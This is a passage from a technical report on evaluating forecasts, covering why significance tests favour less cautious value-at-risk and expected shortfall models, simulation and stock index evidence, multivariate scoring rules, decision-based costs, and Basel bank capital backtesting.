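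The same is true of prediction intervals. The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty for a miss, which is an outcome outside the interval. If neither of two intervals misses, their scores differ only by the difference in width. In simulations, a test that Coelho developed typically needed about 190 to 240 misses to tell an interval that was too narrow from the correct one. This number hardly changed as the intended share of misses fell from 20% to 0.5%, so the number of days needed grew about fortyfold.

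### Why the test favours the less cautious forecast

When there are few exceedances, the Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour the forecast with the lower risk estimate. Suppose this forecast scores 0.1 better than the other on ordinary days and 3.9 worse on exceedance days. If exceedance days have a probability of 2.5%, the expected difference in score is zero. The table shows the test results for different numbers of exceedances in 250 days, with negative values favouring the forecast with the lower risk estimate.

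| Exceedances | Average difference | Standard error | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.068 | 0.023 | −3.0 |
| 6 | −0.004 | 0.039 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 0.124 | 0.058 | 2.1 |

A window with two exceedances and one with ten are about equally far from the expected number, but only the window with two gives a significant result. Few exceedances move the average towards the less cautious forecast and make the standard error small, whereas many move it towards the more cautious forecast but make the standard error larger. In this example, the less cautious forecast comes out significantly better in 5.0% of windows and the more cautious one in 0.5%, although both figures should be 2.5%.

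Coelho found the same pattern in simulations of two interval forecasts with equal expected scores. The table shows how often the narrower of two 99% intervals tested as significantly better, which should again happen 2.5% of the time.

| Distribution of outcomes | Days | Expected misses | Diebold–Mariano | Bootstrap-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 250 | 7 | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Normal | 1,000 | 29 | 4.3% | 1.2% |
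| Normal | 4,000 | 115 | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Heavy-tailed | 250 | 4 | 18.6% | 6.4% |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 16 | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| Heavy-tailed | 4,000 | 63 | 5.2% | 2.9% |

The bootstrap-t test uses the same statistic but takes its critical values from resampled data. It repeatedly samples the observed days with replacement and computes the statistic for each sample. The distribution of these values reflects the skewness of the differences. Two standard small-sample corrections changed the error rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, because they adjust the variance estimate but don't account for skewness.

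### Seven stock indices

Coelho also tested real forecasts for seven stock indices, including the S&P 500, the DAX and the Nikkei 225, using returns from January 2000 to September 2026. Six common models forecast value-at-risk and expected shortfall one day ahead, giving 15 pairs for each index. Coelho compared each pair on the FZ0 loss in separate windows of 250 days and checked whether significant results agreed with the ranking on all the remaining days.

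| Result in 250-day windows | Tail share 2.5% | Tail share 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of exceedance days per pair | 9 | 4 |
| Tests with a significant result | 17.8% | 18.0% |
| Significant results favouring the less cautious model | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Of these, contradicted by the remaining days | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| Results favouring the more cautious model, contradicted | 6.9% | 10.5% |

At a tail share of 2.5%, the remaining days contradicted about 51 of 277 results for the less cautious model and 7 of 102 for the more cautious one. The median number of exceedance days is nine rather than six because a day counts if the loss exceeds either model's value-at-risk, and because several models had more exceedances than intended.

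The tests are not independent, because pairs share the same returns and the indices often fall together. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the difference between 18.4% and 6.9% is 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points. The ranking on the remaining days is also only an estimate, and a model may really have been better in one year. But neither point obviously explains why results for the less cautious model are contradicted more often.

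The bootstrap-t test removed most of the imbalance. At a tail share of 2.5%, 51% of its significant results favoured the less cautious model. The remaining days contradicted 12.9% of these results and 9.5% of the other significant results. At a tail share of 1%, the contradiction rates were still 14.2% and 6.3%.

### What no test can establish about expected shortfall

Without an assumption about extreme losses, no test can show that the less cautious of two expected shortfall forecasts is better. Suppose two forecasters both report a value-at-risk of 3%, but the first puts expected shortfall at 4% and the second at 5%. With a tail share of 2.5%, each percentage point of loss beyond 3% adds 10 to the first forecaster's FZ0 loss and 8 to the second's. If the first forecaster's FZ0 loss is 0.01 lower on an average day, a daily probability of 1 in 10,000 of a loss of about 53% would cancel that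 advantage. A sample of 250 days has a 97.5% chance of containing no such loss.

A known limit on the possible loss solves the problem because it limits how much the unseen days can matter. Without one, a longer sample could still miss even rarer and larger losses that would have the same effect.

Concluding that the less cautious forecast is worse needs no such assumption. An evaluator can cap every extreme loss before computing the scores, which can only make that forecast look better. If it still scores significantly worse, the result also holds for the original losses. Over the full period, at a tail share of 2.5%, Coelho's test showed that one model was significantly worse in 48% of the pairs of stock index models, but only on the days when that model was the less cautious one. It never showed this within a single 250-day window.

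### How often the test finds the better risk model

Simulations show how often the test identifies a model known to be better. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, drew returns from a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution and compared the correct forecast with a normal distribution of the same variance. The table shows the results for a joint score of value-at-risk and expected shortfall at a tail share of 2.5%.

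| Days | Correct model significantly better | Normal model significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| 500 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| 2,500 | 23.0% | 0.2% |

After one year, a significant result was about 26 times more likely to favour the wrong model than the right one. After ten years, significant results almost always favoured the right model, but more than three-quarters of the tests were still inconclusive. Simulations in which volatility changed over time gave similar results.

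The normal model's value-at-risk is almost exactly right in this comparison, at 1.960 standard deviations instead of 1.963. But its expected shortfall is 2.34 instead of 2.82, 17% too low. An evaluator who only counted exceedances would probably never notice the error.

At a tail share of 5%, the test favoured the correct model in 13.9% of one-year samples and the normal model in 0.1%. Bauer attributes such improvements to the less extreme quantile, but the normal model's error also changes direction. At 5%, its value-at-risk is too high, at 1.64 instead of 1.51, which worsens its score on ordinary days. The test's usual bias therefore probably helps the correct model here.

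Bauer also simulated forecasters who deliberately report the wrong quantile. When asked for the loss exceeded with probability 1%, one reports the loss exceeded with probability 2%, which understates the risk, and another reports the loss exceeded with probability 0.5%, which overstates it. With 251 days of data, the test detected the understatement in 2.5% of samples and the overstatement in 14.4%. A bank that understates its risk is therefore much harder to catch in the first year than one that overstates it. With 2,500 days, the detection rates were 51.7% for the understatement and 45.1% for the overstatement.

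### Too few scenarios in too many dimensions

When a forecast consists of simulated scenarios, its score also depends on which scenarios the model drew. Suppose the outcomes contribute 4 to the variance of the daily score differences and this simulation noise contributes $400/m$, where $m$ is the number of scenarios. With 100 scenarios the total variance is 8, and with 1,000 it is 4.4, so the evaluator needs a little over half as many days for the same precision. More scenarios than that would hardly help, because the variance can't fall below 4.

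Marcotte and colleagues used up to 16,384 scenarios in their simulations. They sized each error so that the log score would detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes. The table shows how often other scores detected some of these errors with the best number of scenarios, averaged over forecasts with 16 to 4,096 components.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
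| Wrong mean in every component | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Wrong spread in every component | 0.52–0.57 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Wrong skewness in every component | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Missing correlation between all components | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Missing correlation within pairs | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| One peak instead of two | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

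Rates near 0.1 are barely better than chance. The CRPS reaches 0.09 for missing correlations only because the test has a 5% false positive rate and the table uses the most favourable number of scenarios. The variogram score doesn't detect a wrong mean shared by all components, and no score in the table detects a second peak. Even the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits these normal distributions, detects missing correlations much less often than the log score.

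The errors are small, which partly explains the low detection rates. With 16 components, omitting a correlation of 0.21 between all of them is enough for the log score to detect the error 80% of the time. For larger correlations, all the scores except the CRPS eventually detected the error every time.

The CRPS and energy score detected a wrong mean reliably only with more scenarios than components. With fewer, their detection rates fell below 0.2, and Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the two scores would need about 300 outcomes instead of 30 to match the log score. The small size of the error suggests that simulation noise hides it. With 4,096 components, the mean of each is wrong by only 0.014 standard deviations, while the average of 1,000 scenarios is typically off by 0.032 by chance. The noise falls below the error only with about 5,000 scenarios.

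They also tested a more realistic case, using a model of solar power output with 9,864 components, 100 scenarios and 30 outcomes. They treated the model's forecasts as the truth and introduced errors that would reduce a power company's profit. Removing all correlations reduced profit by 2.3%, and both the energy score and the variogram score detected this error almost every time. Adding a constant to every value reduced profit by 5.1%, but the energy score detected it in less than 20% of tests and the variogram score in 5%. The CRPS detected the added constant but not the missing correlations. With data on air pollution and electricity use, the energy score detected missing correlations only about a third of the time.

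Comparisons of machine-learning models often use far less data than these results show they need. Marcotte and colleagues list six popular data sets with 240 to 60,000 components. Researchers typically use 100 to 1,000 scenarios and only 5 to 57 outcomes for these data sets. One of these data sets, on electricity use, covers 5,790 points in time, but most studies evaluate forecasts in only seven windows. Using more of the data for evaluation would leave less for training, but it would make the rankings much more reliable.

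## Which measure suits which decision

A shop must order stock before it knows demand, which will be 50, 100 or 150 units with equal probability. Each missing unit costs the shop 9 and each surplus unit costs 1. In the table, each possible order serves as a point forecast of demand.

| Order | MAE | RMSE | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 64.5 | 450.0 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 166.7 |
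| 150 | 50.0 | 64.5 | 50.0 |

The mean and median of demand are both 100, so 100 is the best forecast under MAE and RMSE. But ordering 150 costs less than a third as much as ordering 100. MAE and RMSE also give 50 and 150 the same score, although ordering 50 costs nine times as much as ordering 150.

Ordering one more unit costs a shop 1 if demand is no higher than the current order and saves it 9 if demand is higher. The extra unit is worth ordering if the probability of higher demand is above 10%, so the best order is the 90% quantile. In general, the best quantile level is the cost of a missing unit divided by the sum of the costs of a missing unit and an unsold one. The shop's cost is ten times the quantile score at the 90% level, so this score ranks demand forecasts by how much they would cost the shop.

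### From the cost to the measure

A user who enters one number per component into a plan needs only a point forecast. MAE is the right measure if the cost of an error is proportional to its size and the same in both directions, and RMSE if the cost grows with the square of the error. If errors in one direction cost more, as in the shop, the evaluator can use the quantile score at the level that follows from the costs.

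Users whose costs keep changing need the whole distribution. *Expert Group Report on Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions* (Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues, 2019) describes a user who can pay $C$ for a precaution against a loss of $L$. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is greater than $C/L$. For example, a precaution that costs 2 and prevents a loss of 20 is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 10%. In wind power, $C$ and $L$ usually change constantly, so a forecast of one fixed quantile is not enough.

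Dependence between the components affects the average cost only if the cost is based on a combination of them, such as their total, maximum or difference, rather than being a sum of separate costs for each component.

### Two sites with separate or shared stock

Suppose the shop has two sites, each with the demand distribution above. If each site keeps its own stock, each should order 150, and the average total cost is 100 regardless of how the two demands depend on each other. A joint forecast would therefore not improve the orders, and the average of the two sites' quantile scores is a suitable measure.

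The owner might still want a joint forecast to judge the risk. If the demands are always equal, the two sites' combined cost is 200 in the worst third of cases. If they always move in opposite directions, so that one site needs 150 when the other needs 50, the combined cost is always 100.

If both sites draw on one shared stock, only total demand matters, and the best order depends on how demand at one site is related to demand at the other. The table shows the expected cost of three orders.

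| Order for both sites | Demands always equal | Demands independent | Demands always opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 333.3 | 222.2 | 0 |
| 250 | 216.7 | 105.6 | 50 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the demands are always opposite, their total is always 200, and an order of 200 meets it exactly. A forecaster who assumed independence would order 300 and waste 100 every time. The same assumption would do no harm if the demands were always equal, because 300 would still be the best order.

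This depends on the costs. If a missing unit cost 7 instead of 9, the best order assuming independent demands would be 250. If the demands were in fact always equal, that order would cost 183.3 on average, while the best order would cost 100.

Dependence can have the opposite effect on other combinations of the two demands. Suppose the owner has to send an extra van whenever at least one site needs 150 units. The probability of this is 1/3 if the demands are always equal, 5/9 if they are independent and 2/3 if they are always opposite. Equal demands are therefore the best case for the van, although they are the worst for the shared stock. An evaluator who knows which combination matters can compute it for every scenario and for the outcome, then score the resulting forecast. For the shared stock, the combination is total demand, and the score is the quantile score at the 90% level.

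### Reporting, scheduling and trading

A utility that reports expected demand, or adds up hourly forecasts for a budget, needs mean forecasts, so RMSE is suitable. In energy trading, according to Möhrlen and colleagues, the cost of an error is usually proportional to its size, so they prefer MAE to squared error. MAE is suitable only if a shortfall and a surplus of the same size cost about the same. Otherwise the trader, like the shop, needs a quantile.

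Neither MAE nor RMSE works well for a decision that depends on an event, such as a sudden rise in wind power, known as a ramp. Möhrlen and colleagues compare three forecasts of a ramp. The forecast with the right speed and duration but the wrong timing has an MAE of 0.08, the one with the wrong level has 0.06, and the one with the wrong speed has 0.05. The first has the worst MAE, although it could be the most useful to an operator who needs to know how fast other power plants must respond.

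One suggestion for users concerned with events such as ramps (rapid rises or falls) is to count how many were forecast correctly. The critical success index divides that count by the number of events that were forecast, occurred, or both. If a forecaster predicts 8 ramps, 10 occur and 6 match, the index is 6/(8 + 10 − 6), or 0.5. The evaluator must decide in advance how large a timing error still counts as a match. If forecasters can supply probabilities, the Brier score is more useful, because users with different costs will want to act at different probabilities.

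### Bank capital

Banks hold capital against large trading losses, so they need to measure the size of losses in the tail. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank regulation, requires a bank with an approved model to calculate expected shortfall every day at the 97.5% level, which covers the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The calculation starts from losses over ten days and extends the period to as long as 120 days for risks that are slow to sell or hedge.

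The rules limit how much a bank can lower its measured risk by using its own model of dependence between risks. The bank calculates one expected shortfall for all its risks together and one for each broad class, such as interest rates or shares. The result is the average of the joint figure and the sum of the separate ones. If two classes have expected shortfalls of 60 and 40 separately and 70 together, the result is (70 + 100)/2 = 85. The bank's model implies a diversification benefit of 30, but the bank can count only 15.

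The bank has to calculate this expected shortfall for its current portfolio under a year of severe market stress, using data that go back to at least 2007, so it is not a forecast for the next ten days. In calm markets, it should be far above the expected shortfall of the actual loss distribution, and it would get a poor FZ0 loss even if the bank had calculated it correctly. A bank that wants to compare models with FZ0 should use the models' ordinary daily forecasts.

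The Basel Committee's regulatory backtest tests value-at-risk rather than expected shortfall. Banks must count the days in the past 250 on which the loss exceeded the one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level. They do this once for actual losses and once for the losses that the previous day's positions would have made without further trading. The higher count determines a multiplier for the capital requirement.

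| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

A correct 99% value-at-risk model averages 2.5 exceedances in 250 days. If exceedances are independent, it has an 11% chance of five or more, which would put it outside the green zone. A model with exceedances on 2% of days, twice as many as intended, has a 44% chance of staying inside it. The count also ignores the size of the losses, so a loss just above the value-at-risk counts as much as one ten times as large. A model can therefore pass the test while greatly understating expected shortfall.

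An individual trading desk has to stop using its model for capital purposes if its losses exceed its 99% value-at-risk more than 12 times in a year, or its 97.5% value-at-risk more than 30 times. Using two levels gives some information about the shape of the tail, but the limits are generous. A desk whose losses exceed its 99% value-at-risk on 4% of days, four times too often, would expect only ten exceedances a year.

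The standard allows banks to run other statistical tests. A joint score such as FZ0 is a sensible addition for choosing between models, but exceedances are so scarce that one year of data will rarely show which model is better.

National rules may differ from the Basel figures above, because major jurisdictions were still working on their versions in early December 2026. The US proposal builds on the 2017 Basel agreement with adjustments for US markets, according to the Federal Reserve. It would apply market-risk requirements only to banks with at least $5 billion in trading assets and liabilities, up from $1 billion. Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, reports that the Fed's board will vote on the final rules on December 10. In May, Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported that the Commission plans permanent changes to the EU's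 version to keep competition with US banks fair. The UK's bank supervisor, the PRA, proposed to adopt the Basel expected shortfall model and to give permission to use it desk by desk.

### Storage, paths and networks

A battery owner makes money from price differences between hours. Suppose the owner can buy one unit at one of the four hours in the toy example and sell it later the same day without losing any energy. The prices turn out to be 40, 50, 45 and 70, so the best plan is to buy at midnight and sell at 18:00 for a profit of 30. The table shows what the owner would earn by following each of three point forecasts.

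| Forecast | Energy score | Variogram score, $p=1$ | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 55, 80 (always 10 too high) | 20.0 | 0 | 30 |
| 51.25 in every hour | 22.8 | 4,150 | 0 |
| 70, 60, 65, 40 (upside down) | 48.0 | 0 | −5 |

The forecast that is always 10 too high leads to the best plan, because the bias cancels out when the owner buys and sells. The flat forecast gives the owner no reason to trade. Its energy score is only slightly worse, but its variogram score is much worse. The upside-down forecast leads the owner to buy at 06:00 and sell at noon, at a loss. Its variogram score is still perfect, because every gap has the right size, but the energy score detects the error. Both scores are therefore worth using for storage, though the profit from following each forecast's plan is a more direct measure if the evaluator can simulate it.

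Many other decisions depend on how a quantity develops over time. *Foundation Model Forecasts* gives the example of a dam manager who plans releases and needs a range that will contain the river's flow on all of the next seven days. Separate daily ranges are not enough. If a forecast has a 95% interval for each of 24 hours, the chance that all 24 outcomes fall inside their intervals is only 29% when the hours are independent and 95% when they are perfectly dependent. By contrast, a manufacturer who monitors a furnace's temperature minute by minute can use separate intervals, because each alarm concerns only one moment.

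A model's output format can rule it out before any scoring. *Foundation Model Forecasts* finds that two-thirds of the pretrained models it surveys produce only point forecasts or separate distributions for each time step. Neither format describes dependence, so users would have to add it through further assumptions. Models that supply only the quantiles from 10% to 90% are also unsuitable for expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, because users can't reliably estimate such rare losses from those quantiles.

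### The user's own cost or a general score

If the user's costs are known, the most direct measure is the average cost of the decisions each forecast leads to. This measure is also a proper scoring rule, because a user who knows the true distribution can choose the action that minimizes expected cost, and no other forecast can lead to a lower expected cost.

General scores can penalize a harmless error and an expensive one equally. In the shared-stock example, suppose the forecaster assumes the two demands are independent. If they are actually always equal, the expected energy score is 36.0, compared with 31.4 for a correct forecast. If they are always opposite, the scores are again 36.0 and 31.4, but the assumption costs 100 instead of nothing. In the solar power simulations by Marcotte and colleagues, the energy score was also worse at detecting the more expensive of two errors.

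Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, argues for scoring financial forecasts by the user's own cost. A slightly more confident forecast can lead to much larger trades, and the trading costs can outweigh the gain in accuracy. Weighted scores such as the threshold-weighted CRPS do not solve this, because they depend on the forecast and the outcome but not on that day's trading costs or whether the investor has reached a trading limit.

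Wright tested a method that corrects forecasts of stock index futures, giving more weight to errors that would lead to costly trades. It reduced the loss from the resulting decisions by more than 30% compared with uncorrected forecasts, and the share of cases in which the investor hit a limit fell from 16.0% to 5.1%. This supports the argument that overconfident forecasts cause excessive trading, but part of the gain may come from the correction itself rather than the weights. The strategy still lost money during a market decline, though its Sharpe ratio (average return relative to its variability) rose from −3.62 to −2.29.

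The main argument for general scores is that one forecast often has many users, but they can also help a single user whose costs change. Suppose a shop's forecast gives demands of 50, 100 and 150 units probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, when each really has a probability of one third. If a missing unit costs 9 and a leftover unit costs 1, the shop orders 150 with either this forecast or the correct one, so its costs are the same. The expected CRPS is worse for the wrong forecast, at 35.8 compared with 22.2. If the cost of a missing unit later falls to 1.5, the correct forecast leads to an order of 100 and an expected cost of 41.7, while the wrong one still leads to an order of 150 and an expected cost of 50.

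General scores are also averages of costs. If many shops have costs for a missing and a surplus unit that add up to 2, and every split between the two is equally common, their average cost is the CRPS. The energy score extends this average to all weighted sums of the components. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whose costs should count. A shop that loses nine times as much on a missing unit as on a surplus one has little reason to care about the average over all splits, but a weather service cannot tailor its evaluation to one customer.

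When a forecast has one user with stable, well-understood costs and enough data, that user's cost should be the main score. A strictly proper general score is better when the users are unknown or the forecast has to remain useful for new decisions. Calculating both is useful because if a model does well on a general score but leads to high costs, the cause may be the decision rule.

### What to report together

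Möhrlen and colleagues recommend reporting several measures, because each covers only some aspects of a forecast. They suggest that a user who needs a single number for several applications weight each application's measure by the importance of that application. The table gives a main score for each common case and what to report with it.

| Decision | Main score | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Report or add up expected amounts | RMSE of the mean forecast | MAE of the median forecast |
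| Choose an amount for each component, with unequal costs | Quantile score at the level set by the costs | Share of outcomes above the quantile |
| Compare risk models for a portfolio | FZ0 loss of the portfolio | Number of exceedances |
| Plan storage or a network | Cost of the resulting plan, or energy score if the cost is unknown | Variogram score and CRPS of each component |
| Serve unknown users | Energy score | CRPS of each component, variogram score, and MAE or RMSE |

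A point error is useful even in the last case because it is easy to interpret. Users who worry about rare, large misses may also want the average of the worst errors. Every score needs a simple baseline for comparison and an estimate of how much of the difference between them could be due to chance.

The evaluator should choose the main score before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to pick one that favours a particular model. In a simulation in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, each of three forecasters ranks first on a different measure. The statistician has the lowest squared error, the pessimist has the lowest absolute error, and the optimist has the lowest absolute error divided by the forecast (0.87, against 0.97 for the statistician and 19.24 for the pessimist).

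Announcing the score in advance also lets forecasters prepare the right forecast. Without an announcement, researchers and businesses may aim for different targets. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* reports that 21 of the 32 papers with forecast comparisons in a leading forecasting journal's 2008 volume used squared error. It also cites a 2007 survey of businesses in which only 9% of respondents used squared error, while 44% used percentage errors.

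Besides choosing a score, the evaluator needs to fix the test period, the scaling of the components, any thresholds or tail shares, and the treatment of missing forecasts. Möhrlen and colleagues warn that forecasters can often tell which days will be difficult. If the evaluator ignores missing forecasts, a forecaster can improve their average score by submitting nothing on those days, when users may need a forecast most. One remedy is to fill each gap with the baseline forecast.

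If another score later turns out to fit the decision better, the evaluator can report it as an additional result and use it as the main score on new data.
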